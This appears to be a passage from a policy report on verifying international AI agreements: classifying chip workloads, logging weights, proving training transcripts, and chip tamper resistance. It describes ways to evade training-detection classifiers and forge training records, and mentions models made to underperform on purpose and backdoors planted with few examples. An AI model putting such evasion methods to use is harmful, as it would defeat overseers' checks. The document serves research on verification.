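A summary might at least be enough to determine which chips don't need snapshots. Researchers do this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort workloads into types. One classifier identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model in the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a working computer cluster whose users had no reason to hide anything. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against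 deliberate evasion.

Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published such a test. They used nine measurements that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic on the chip's connection to its host computer. Software read them once a second without noticeably slowing the work. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200, and trained a classifier to detect whether a chip was training a model.

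Across all the recordings, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It detected 98.9 per cent of training but also raised a false alarm for about 3 per cent of other work. If that rate held for 100,000 chips doing only permitted inference, about 3,000 would be wrongly flagged as training at any moment. A verifier can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold, but the classifier would then miss more training.

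In each of five rounds, the researchers then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on the results. The disguises included mixing training with inference, slowing the chip's clock, padding the work with idle time, and imitating cryptocurrency mining.

In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier, which judged the measurements in five-second windows. One trick was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two windows, so that training took up 40 per cent of the time but each window contained mostly other work. In another, the attacker ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy gave a low probability of training. Such tricks evaded the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time.

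The classifier caught every example of a trick it had already seen. Its results against unseen tricks are more useful to a verifier. It detected an average of 95.2 per cent of those when the attackers had not studied the classifier, and 43 to 87 per cent when they had.

The most successful disguise used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that hiding training this way somewhat limits what the model can learn. LoRA would be a poor way to train a large model from scratch, but it could be adequate for giving an existing model a forbidden skill.

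Rahman and Tajdari think the defender has a lasting advantage because training uses about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. An owner can spread the extra energy use over time but cannot avoid it. The physics is sound, but the nine measurements do not include how much text the chip processed. Anyone who sees high energy use in the record has to infer whether the chip was training or just answering more requests.

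The tests on several chips at once gave the most encouraging results, detecting at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training. However, the largest machines had eight chips, and all the recordings total about 117 hours of chip time. A frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips for weeks, may well be easier to recognise, but these experiments do not show that it is.

More detailed measurements are available, but they slow the work down. Rahman and Tajdari compare their method with WAVE, which reads 24 performance counters through a debugging tool. WAVE can distinguish families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but the work takes at least 13 times as long.

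Scher and Thiergart suggest improving the examples the classifier learns from instead. An inspector would have temporary access to a data centre's code and record the measurements while it ran its usual, approved workloads. The classifier would learn what normal work looks like in that data centre, much as technicians calibrate an enrichment monitor on the pipe where it will operate. If the pattern later changed, the inspector would ask to see the code again.

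All these results depend on the measurements being genuine. In a data centre, software under the owner's control reads the counters, so the owner could invent readings or replay some from a harmless job. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier cannot fix this. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chip protects the counters, signs the readings and runs an unaltered classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp measured power with a probe outside the chip instead of using the chip's counters.

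### What chips and fleet software report already

Data-centre chips already collect much of what a workload summary would contain. Ansari lists counters on the H100 for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its connections. A verifier could in principle adapt them with little new circuitry. But engineers designed these counters to find faults rather than detect cheating, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to count operations and the weakest against a determined adversary.

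A purpose-built counter would be more secure. One proposal that Ansari reviews would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each tracking how much computation the owner was still allowed. Together, the blocks would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100. As of April 2026, nobody had built a working prototype of any such counter.

Cloud companies also track how many chips each customer uses, for how long and in what arrangement, so that they can bill customers and plan capacity. A regulator could use these records immediately, but they do not cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can divide a job among several providers.

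In May 2026 Nvidia made a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence generally available. A small program on each server sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud, where the operator can view them on a dashboard. When Nvidia first announced the service, it listed measurements of power, utilisation, memory bandwidth, the health of connections, configuration and errors. The service also uses attestation to check the integrity of the chips. It is free for owners of Nvidia's three latest generations of data-centre hardware, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

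Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence resembles the IAEA's remote monitoring in form, and TechSpot reports that its dashboard shows where the chips are. But owners choose whether to install the program, and Nvidia built it to help them run their machines. Converge Digest describes the service as read-only and reports Nvidia's assurance that it contains no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

The service makes it plausible that collecting summaries from very large numbers of chips would be affordable. It is not evidence that owners would accept the same arrangement if a foreign inspectorate received the data, or that the readings would resist falsification. Nvidia's listed measurements do not include copies or hashes of the weights.

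### How close is weight logging?

Scher and Thiergart (report dated November 2024, preprint released June 2025) rate on-chip weight logging as medium feasibility and estimate that it would take one to five years to design and implement. Medium means that the idea needs some new technology, but fewer than 200 experts could probably develop it within a year. The rating covers both a short hash stored on the chip and a full copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

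Scher and Thiergart give a higher rating to a registry of training transcripts that the data centre keeps itself, which they think could be ready in under a year. Logs from individual chips would make the registry harder to falsify. They think logging is probably worth attempting even on existing chips, whose security may be weak.

The range of one to five years assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and is counted from when governments make that effort, so it is not a forecast. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic. They describe the ratings as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

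Ansari was more cautious in 2026. He classed weight snapshots, together with the methods for checking them, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Any version that needs new circuits would also take time to spread. For on-chip counters, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough data centres have the new chips.

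## How could an inspector tell which training run a snapshot came from?

Nobody can tell by looking at a weight shard whether it belongs to a translation program or a tool for breaking into computers. The inspector does not have the model's other shards or know how many there are. The hash on the chip proves only that the chip held these weights at some point.

The shard can still identify the run, because nobody is likely to arrive at the same weights by accident. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a shard of a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 possible values. An owner who has to present a training run that leads to the logged shard should therefore find it hard to present any run but the real one.

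The owner shows which run a snapshot came from with the training transcript, its record of the run's code, settings, ordered data and checkpoints. Shavit notes that the checkpoints may need to include more than the weights. Many training programs keep running averages for each weight and use them to calculate how much to change it, so nobody can resume the run correctly without them.

Small runs also need transcripts if they used chips that the verifier samples. Without a transcript, the verifier cannot tell whether a shard came from a student's experiment or from a forbidden run on thousands of chips.

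An inspector could repeat the whole run, but this would take as much computing as the original. An inspector who did this routinely would need as many chips as all the companies being overseen. Shavit therefore turned to a method that repeats only parts of the run.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief may have the finished weights, but only the real owner should have a convincing history of how they came about. The method works like this:

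1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which data it used in each step.
2. The verifier checks that the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights.
3. The verifier selects some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. For each segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint and repeats the k steps with the recorded data.
5. The verifier accepts the segment if the distance between the recomputed weights and the claimed weights is below a tolerance.

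The distance can be the straight-line distance between two points, with each weight as one coordinate. The tolerance allows for rounding errors, which depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, so two honest repetitions differ slightly.

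These differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier called ResNet-20 for 200 passes through 50,000 pictures. When they repeated single steps, the results differed from the originals by about 0.1 per cent of the distance between two separately trained models. When they repeated the entire run with the same starting weights and data order, the difference was about 95 per cent of that distance. Verifiers therefore have to check a run in segments, starting each one from a saved checkpoint.

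The share of the original computing that the verifier needs is:

segments rerun × steps per segment ÷ total steps

For example, a run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500 steps has 200 segments. Rerunning four of them takes 2 per cent of the original computation. For Chinchilla, that would be about 133 days on one H100.

But rerunning only four segments would probably miss a small number of false ones. If the owner had falsified 10 of the 200, four random picks would include at least one of them only 19 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one, the verifier would have to rerun 41 segments, or about a fifth of the run. If only one segment were false, four picks would include it 2 per cent of the time.

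Jia and colleagues' verifier reruns the segments in which the weights changed most, rather than a random selection, because changes in honest training tend to be small and a forger who takes a shortcut usually has to make a large jump somewhere. But a forger who knows this rule also knows which segments have to be genuine. Other researchers soon produced false transcripts that passed the original check, and Shavit wrote in 2023 that the methods in this field still relied on rules of thumb. Passing such a check shows that a transcript avoids the kinds of forgery the check was designed to catch, but it does not prove that the transcript is genuine.

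### A forger who has the real transcript

Shavit needs what he calls proof-of-training-transcript, which is harder to achieve than proof-of-learning. Proof-of-learning has to stop a thief who has the final weights and wants to fake a training history for less than the cost of training. Shavit's forger is the company or state that did the training, so it has the true transcript and can alter the incriminating parts. It may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run, for example if paying double would get it a forbidden model undetected.

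His definition covers both what the prover must do during training and how the verifier checks the result. An acceptable scheme has to meet three conditions:

- The verifier almost always accepts a true transcript.
- The check takes no more than a set amount of time, J.
- No method of forgery that takes less than another amount of time, F, gets a false transcript accepted with more than a set probability.

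A transcript counts as false only if its data or settings differ substantially from the real ones. The aim is to keep J small and make F so large that forgery is impractical. Shavit had no scheme that provably does this.

Some forgeries take no extra computation. An owner could claim that the logged shard was part of the random starting point, from before training. It could also report one long run as ten short ones, each starting where the last ended, to stay under a limit on computation. Jia and colleagues test statistically whether starting weights look random. In their experiments, the test could detect training after seven steps on average for ResNet-20, and after one for the larger ResNet-50. But a careful forger can get past such tests because they are loose.

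Seeding is a stricter solution. A public program turns a short number, the seed, into the full list of starting weights, and the verifier runs the same program to check that it gets the same list. Nobody could find a short seed that happened to produce a trained model. But many legitimate runs start from an earlier model. For these, Jia and colleagues would require a separate proof for the earlier model, and for each model before it, back to a random start.

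The verifier also has only a shard of the model, so an owner could try to forge a history for that shard and invent the rest. Shavit argues informally that this is about as hard as forging a history for the whole model. The invented layers would have to send exactly the right signals into the real ones at every step, and they would also need a believable training history.

The verifier may be able to limit how much computing a forger can use, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing this with compute accounting. If the verifier already knows what nearly all of the owner's chips were doing, the owner can use no more computing for a forgery than the declared work would have taken. This removes one of the forger's two advantages, but only if the accounts are accurate, and even an honest owner's accounts can have large gaps.

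### Committing to the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) was the first serious attempt at a solution. It focuses on the data and does not address the settings.

A forger can fake a transcript by making up training examples that push the current weights in any direction, including towards the logged snapshot. The forger has to know those weights when it chooses the data, so Choi and colleagues make the prover choose the data first.

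The prover hashes every item in its dataset, joins the hashes with a number it chooses, and hashes the result. This last hash is the seed, and it determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the prover changes one letter in one document, it gets different starting weights and a different order. It can't work backwards from the starting weights it wants to a dataset that would produce them.

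Shavit proposed that the chip also log a hash of the data and settings when training starts. This would prove that the owner had committed to them before the snapshot existed, much as a mailbox entry does at an enrichment plant.

The verifier still has to check that the model really learned from the declared data. Choi and colleagues found a cheap way to do this without rerunning anything. Language models are slightly better at predicting text they have just trained on than text they have never seen, and the effect fades as training continues. For each item, the verifier calculates:

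memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this item

If the owner says a batch of documents came between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, memorisation of those documents should jump at the sixth. The owner can't choose convenient unseen text for the comparison, because it has to set aside the last items in the order the seed determines.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which Choi and colleagues trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They found the same memorisation effect in the published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have from 70 million to 1 billion weights, and it was stronger in the larger ones. They then simulated four kinds of cheating:

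| Attack | What the prover does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data after it |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints to smooth over the jump | The invented checkpoints have not memorised their data |
| Data addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by rerunning the segment |
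| Data subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | Too many items with little memorisation |

Testing 1 per cent of the data in each segment was enough, and it took about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the original training. For Chinchilla, that would be about 87 days of H100 time, not including reruns of suspicious segments. The test still takes little enough compute to run on every segment. For detecting gluing, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this as more practical than rerunning a random sample, which would probably miss a single false join.

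Data addition matters most for arms control, because an owner with a forbidden dataset would leave it out of the transcript. The memorisation test can't find it, since the verifier doesn't know what text to test for. In the experiments, adding 5 per cent computer code to a single segment, or 50 per cent more of the same kind of text, changed the weights noticeably more than in neighbouring segments. When Choi and colleagues reran the segment with only the declared data, the result did not match the snapshot. If an owner adds data to every segment, no segment stands out, so the verifier also has to rerun a few at random.

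None of these tests would detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This is a serious gap for some rules, because an attacker can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) with only a few examples. The method is better suited to rules about the total amount of training or large quantities of forbidden data. An owner might also hide an addition by temporarily making smaller weight updates than it reports. Choi and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that combined attacks might succeed where single ones failed.

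The paper describes its tests as an opening proposal. It examined only language models, the largest with 1 billion weights, and the memorisation effect weakened towards the end of training. The verifier also had access to all the data and weights, which few developers would accept.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training data are the model's own attempts at a task and the scores they receive. These data don't exist when the run starts, so the owner cannot hash them in advance or use the hash to set their order.

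Shavit, and Choi and colleagues, both acknowledge that their schemes do not cover this. When data arrive in large blocks, a partial remedy is for the owner to hash each block before training on it and derive a new data order from the hash. Each block must be large enough to make guessing a favourable order impractical. But a forger who already knows the current weights can still design the next block around them.

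An owner could instead commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds. The verifier would then rerun the model's attempts from a checkpoint and check whether they matched the recorded ones. This would work only if running a model were exactly repeatable, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports is possible on Nvidia hardware. The method would not work for attempts that depended on a live website or a human's opinion, because those can't be repeated.

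The gap affects the rules themselves. One of Shavit's example rules covers models that learned to write code by reinforcement learning, and his method of tying a snapshot to its data is weakest for that kind of training.

### Can training be made exactly repeatable?

A tolerance lets a forger make many small changes that each stay below it but add up. If honest repetitions of a training run gave identical weights, the verifier could reject any difference. Exact repetition looked unpromising in 2021, when Jia and colleagues tried the PyTorch settings meant to make results repeatable. The error over a full run fell from about 95 to 57 per cent for ResNet-20 but did not fall for ResNet-50. Training also became slower and the model less accurate.

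In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a system for customers who pay another company to adapt a language model for them. The company hashes a record of every training step and saves regular checkpoints. After the company seals the records, the auditor picks some steps at random and repeats them on the same type of chip with the same software. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, and every result matched bit for bit. However, they used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights.

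Making the calculations repeatable slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50 per cent, with the largest slowdown on the longest passages of text. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1 per cent. Shavit thought owners would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent, which suggests they would be reluctant to accept repeatable training at its current speed.

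Checking a few steps can also require repeating many others. In one test, Xia and colleagues planted three false records in a run of 100 steps, and the auditor drew ten steps to check. It found a false record at the eighth and stopped. By then it had repeated 34 steps, because it had to start from the checkpoint before each chosen step and sometimes from an earlier one. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

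Xia and colleagues also tried choosing steps by looking for unusual values in the company's own reports, rather than at random. This cut audit time by 49 to 67 per cent when the company had cheated by training too aggressively on some steps. When the company had skipped steps, which left few unusual values, the audit took 38 per cent longer. The researchers decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of the planted cheating, which a real auditor would not have.

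*ReplayAudit* requires matching hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *OPEN-1B*. They work for Gensyn, which develops software for reproducible training, and trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights from scratch on 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat any step of the run on a single Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the same bits.

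To do this, their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and follows one convention wherever chips normally round differently. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result is the same however many chips share the work. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of chips either. The run stopped and restarted several times, and each time the team repeated some steps and compared the hashes with the earlier ones.

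Training took about 28 days and 80,957 steps. Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Based on the number formats they describe, each checkpoint would take up about 16 gigabytes, and all the checkpoints from the run would take up about 13 terabytes. Shavit expected single checkpoints of large models to require terabytes, which the owner would have to store until an inspector came.

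Open-1B's training was slow for its hardware. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, so training Open-1B on 400 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations. That is roughly 3 per cent of what 48 H100s could nominally do in 28 days, and developers who optimise for speed normally achieve a much higher percentage. The fixed order of addition explains some of the slowdown, but probably not all of it. Chinchilla took about 150 times as many operations, and nobody has published an exactly repeatable run on that scale.

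Exact repetition would also allow a simpler chip log, because the owner would no longer need to keep a copy of every snapshot. The verifier could recompute the shard, hash it and compare the result with the hash on the chip. The firmware would still have to find the weights in memory and record exactly which step they came from. Copying would take up about 14 per cent of the training time of an owner with 100,000 H100s, but exact repetition would make all training 13 to 50 per cent slower, so using it to avoid copying might not be worthwhile.

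### A computer both sides trust

Someone has to rerun the chosen training segments, which requires the data and the weights. Donaghy and colleagues could publish everything because they wanted the model to be open. For developers who need to keep these secret, Shavit proposes rerunning the segments on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both the prover and the verifier have accepted and that has no connection to the outside world.

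At first, the prover gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. For a check, the prover loads the actual files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes and reruns the selected segments. The cluster can then run programs that check whether the training followed the rules, for instance by measuring the finished model's score on an agreed test. The verifier learns whether each check succeeded but never sees the files.

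The cluster would not have to be very large. Using 2 per cent of the original computing, 64 H100s could check Chinchilla in about two days. Rerunning a fifth of the training would take them three weeks.

A harder problem is finding chips that both sides trust and that can reproduce the training. Choi and colleagues do not require a rerun to match the original bit for bit, but their verifier still needs hardware that can repeat a segment of the training, and a prover may use chips that nobody else can buy. They suggest that the prover could rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then test the shorter pieces, repeating the process until the pieces were small enough to check on modest equipment.

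Software like Gensyn's could help more. If it makes the same calculation give the same bits on any chip, rival states could build the cluster from older or simpler chips that both could examine. The prover would also have to use the software for the original run, which would slow it down.

Scher and Thiergart rate both partial rerunning in a trusted data centre and logging weights on the chip as medium feasibility, one to five years away. An inspector would need both, because the log is uninformative without a checked transcript, and the transcript could describe work the chips never did if there were no log to compare it with.

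### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that a calculation was correct without seeing its inputs, could in principle make the trusted cluster unnecessary. The prover would train on its own machines and publish the proof, while keeping the data and weights private. Shavit rejected such methods in 2023 because they were too inefficient for the largest training runs.

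Training is much harder to prove than inference, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). It takes far more computation, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before. Early work by Garg and colleagues covered logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A later system, Kaizen, made it more practical to combine proofs over many training steps.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proofs for fine-tuning a language model by changing only a small set of added weights. Proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. Doubling the number of added weights raised the time per step to 31.2 seconds. A laptop verified the roughly 4-megabyte proof for the whole run in less than a fifth of a second.

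At that rate, a proof covering the 400 billion tokens of Open-1B would take one machine about 104 years. Dividing the work among 48 machines would cut that to just over two years, but 48 chips trained the model in a month. These estimates assume that training changes only the small added set of weights. Proving updates to all the weights takes roughly ten times as much work, according to the paper's comparison with earlier systems.

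*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a prover can certify that a particular checkpoint reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs an auditor chooses, without proving the individual training steps. This takes the same amount of work whether training took a thousand steps or a million. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long a proof of training would take for 14 model designs with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. The estimates come from adding up the times of individual operations on artificial data, not from complete training runs.

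A proof about a finished checkpoint would suit a rule that caps a model's performance on a dangerous task, provided the owner could not make the model underperform on purpose. It would not show what data the model was trained on or how much computing the training used, so the verifier would still need the transcript to check rules on those.

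## What tamper resistance did the designs assume, and do chips have it?

A verifier checks a transcript by comparing the owner's account with a hash that a chip recorded. If the owner can make the chip record a false hash, or none at all during a forbidden run, a false transcript may pass however carefully the verifier checks it. Shavit's design therefore needs a chip that logs accurately for years while its owner keeps it in a private building.

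### What the chip needs

Most of what Shavit asks for is standard in a hardware security module, a component that stores secret keys and does cryptography apart from the rest of a computer. Each feature blocks a particular way to cheat:

| Feature | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A permanent identity, burned into the chip | Showing the inspector a different chip, or secretly selling the registered one |
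| Refusal to start firmware without an approved signature | Running firmware that does not log |
| Protection against going back to older firmware | Reinstalling a version from before logging existed, which also has a valid signature |
| A private key that the owner cannot read | Signing invented log entries in the chip's name |
| Early attestation that logging is on | Installing the logging firmware just before an inspection |
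| Permanent memory that only the firmware can write | Erasing or editing the hashes |

For chips that cannot attest to their firmware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching a host processor that can, and letting the host control the logging.

The log depends on two kinds of key. The chipmaker holds one and uses it to sign approved firmware. Each chip holds its own and uses it to sign log entries and attestations. An attacker who extracts a chip's key can forge that chip's messages, but one who obtains the chipmaker's key can sign firmware that doesn't log, and every chip that trusts the key will accept it. A verifier who distrusts the chipmaker might therefore want to control which firmware is approved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that this may be possible by revoking the chipmaker's key, but the owner would then need the verifier's approval for every security update.

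Attestation shows only what a chip is running at one moment. Approved firmware in March and again in June is no evidence about April. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to cover the time in between:

- an update that makes it impractical to switch off the firmware check
- a secure counter in the hardware that reveals when someone has swapped the firmware
- requests for attestation at random times, which the chip must answer quickly
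- electricity meters that show whether the chip ran continuously

### Would tampering show?

Shavit accepts the general view among hardware security researchers that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both its attestation and its check on firmware signatures. His central assumption is that most of these attacks damage the chip, and that the owner could hardly hide the damage from a later inspection. Remote reports from the chips might be enough to deter most owners. Physical inspections are meant for the few owners, mainly states, that could attack the hardware.

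This standard is easier to meet than full tamper resistance, partly because the owner would have to tamper with so many chips. A run of 10²⁵ operations that finishes in 30 days takes nearly 3,900 H100s, even if they run at full speed throughout. The owner would have to suppress or falsify the log on nearly all of them and hide the damage each time. Ansari thinks that even a state with a specialised laboratory could not economically open and alter thousands of chips one by one.

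The evidence for the assumption is thin. Shavit proposes supplementing the chips with tamper-evident packaging, which would show that someone had opened it, and cites Waksman and Sethumadhavan's *Tamper Evident Microprocessors* (2010). That paper's abstract instead describes small detectors inside a processor that guard against attacks by insiders. Such detectors might help against a dishonest employee at the chipmaker, but they would not obviously help an inspector see that an owner had opened the package.

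For physical attacks, Shavit cites the hardware security researcher Sergei Skorobogatov. An earlier page by Skorobogatov, in *Semi-Invasive Attacks* (2001), distinguishes attacks that destroy a chip's package from those that may leave the device's owner unaware that its keys were stolen. In Shavit's setting the owner is the attacker, so the inspector is the one who might not notice the attack.

An owner who extracted a chip's key without opening the chip could use the key to sign false messages as that chip, and the package would look intact. Forging a log stored on the chip would be harder, because the owner would also have to change memory that only the firmware can write. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the private key the main security issue for a related proposal, in which chips would report their own location.

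An owner could also have engineers take one chip apart to find a flaw in the firmware, then exploit that flaw on thousands of others without physically tampering with them. Only the first chip would be damaged, and the owner could report it as broken. Under Shavit's system, many missing or unrecognisable chips would prompt an investigation, but a single loss would be routine.

### What an inspector could examine

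In Shavit's inspection, the verifier first checks that the chip's serial number matches the one it requested. The number can often be read both on the chip and through software. The verifier then copies the log and checks the logging mechanism for signs of tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the servers to a neutral site, after removing storage drives and other sensitive parts.

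All of this leaves the chip usable, but the inspector can physically examine only the outside. An H100's circuits and memory share a package under a cooler. Technicians remove coolers during repairs, so the inspector would have to distinguish suspicious marks from ordinary wear.

A record of what the chip looked like when it was new would help reveal tampering. The IAEA keeps such records for its metal seals, and chip factories might be able to do something similar. Ansari mentions physical unclonable functions, which turn tiny, accidental differences between chips into a fingerprint. They could show that a chip was the one on the register, but he notes that their security and feasibility need more research. A matching fingerprint would also not prove that nobody had taken the key.

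A laboratory has to destroy a chip to see its circuits. Semiconductor companies already do this when they investigate faults or patent disputes. They remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving time by scanning only the security components and dividing the work among several machines.

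The verifier could afford to destroy some chips. Suppose an owner of 100,000 H100s had altered the circuits of 3,900, enough for the 30-day run described above. If the verifier picked 58 chips at random, it would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 each, the 58 chips would cost about $1.7 million, plus the laboratory work. This assumes the laboratory can recognise an alteration, and the inspection would not catch an owner who had only stolen keys.

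Shavit does not report a trial in which inspectors tried to pick tampered AI chips out of a batch, but he recommends that companies practise inspections with nonprofits and government bodies. Such an exercise could test his assumption fairly cheaply if one team tampered with some of the chips beforehand without telling the inspectors which.

### An instrument that belongs to the inspected party

Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should meet the same standard as the IAEA's equipment, whose seals and enclosures reveal tampering but don't prevent it. The standard is sensible, but the IAEA can meet it more easily because it chooses and checks its own cameras. In Shavit's design, the monitoring instrument is the training chip itself, which a company makes and the inspected party buys and runs.

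*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains why this last point makes security harder. A company may have to delay or replace a whole AI chip to strengthen the part that does the logging. Security can also slow a chip down, and one expert consulted for the report said it is "very difficult" to convince hardware companies to give up performance for it. A camera in an enrichment plant doesn't have to train models, so it can be slow and simple.

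A verifier that supplies its own equipment can also buy it from companies it trusts. It can also run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers, so that a hidden fault in one device would show up as a difference in their results.

### If the chipmaker is in on it

An American inspector at a Chinese data centre might have to rely on chips and firmware from Huawei, and a Chinese inspector in the United States would have the same problem with Nvidia. In a footnote, Shavit raises the possibility that the chipmaker and the owner could together create firmware with a backdoor that disables logging.

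His central assumption fails here because the owner has no reason to open a chip that left the factory with the backdoor already in it. The firmware's signature would be valid and the package undamaged. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain attack a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one design change can affect an entire production run.

Shavit considers a complete solution beyond the scope of his paper, but he recommends open-source roots of trust. A root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds the keys and checks the first piece of firmware before letting it start. Each piece of firmware then checks the next, so an error at the root undermines every later check. If the design is public, rival governments can each have their own engineers search it for backdoors.

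Google's OpenTitan project has produced one such design, and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, has another called Caliptra. Shavit wrote in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build Caliptra into their chips. If they do, their own commercial reasons will have led them to pay for part of what a verifier needs.

But a public design does not prove that the chip in the server matches it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the root of trust could be a decoy that does not control the chip. Attestation cannot rule this out, because malicious firmware could give a false report about itself. The verifier would have to watch the chips being made or take apart a random sample, and then confirm that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip.

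The design could also contain a backdoor that the first reviewers missed. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would give stronger assurance, but it takes a lot of work and works best on small, simple components. This favours a separate module that handles only security, with a design small enough for both sides to study completely.

Designers may also refuse to disclose how the rest of the chip works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that further disclosure may do limited harm because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. This is unlikely to reassure a chip company, since its competitors may not have the designs for its next product.

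### Security on current chips

Nvidia's H100 already has several items on Shavit's list, which an engineer could build on to make Shavit's log. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture. The chip checks its firmware's signature at startup and can produce attestation reports, which a secure part of the host processor verifies.

Nvidia built these features for cloud computing, where customers want to keep their data secret on someone else's machine. Ansari quotes a RAND study which found that the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", where the GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. A cloud company could lose business if customers caught it attacking its own chips, but a government running a forbidden project may have much less to lose.

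The H100's security features include confidential computing, which hides a program and its data during use, even from the machine's owner. Shavit's log does not strictly need this feature, but it could help a verifier test a secret model. Confidential computing has a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust products.

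*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on interviews with 18 experts, concluded in 2025 that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust enough. One reason is that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia also said that it had no programme to reward people who report flaws. Its chips lack a dedicated security module and instead use a processor that also handles other tasks, which gives an attacker more possible weaknesses to exploit.

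These practices can improve. The report notes that bypassing the firmware check on iPhones was common in the early and mid-2010s, but that publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. It also says that existing AI chips may turn out to be secure enough. However, companies cannot repair a flaw in the circuits of a chip they have already sold, or update the small amount of firmware written permanently into it.

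*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that tamper protection may need to be unusually reliable for this purpose, because an owner who secretly evaded the rules could gain a large economic or military advantage. It recommends formal verification of the software and routine audits against a standard for AI hardware, modelled on FIPS, the US government's information security standards.

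Ansari's 2026 review is the broadest of these assessments. He rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms for overseeing AI on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that products or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" ideas have no clear route to being built. The ratings most relevant to a chip log are:

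| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres and factories | Currently deployable |
| Register of chips and their owners | Near-term |
| Attestation that builds on existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training, including weight snapshots | Requires R&D |
| On-chip counters of operations | Requires R&D |
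| Large runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

Ansari took the ratings from published accounts and did not test any chips. When sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. The ratings still show that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. Attestation gets two ratings because the same feature may be good enough for one prover but not for another.

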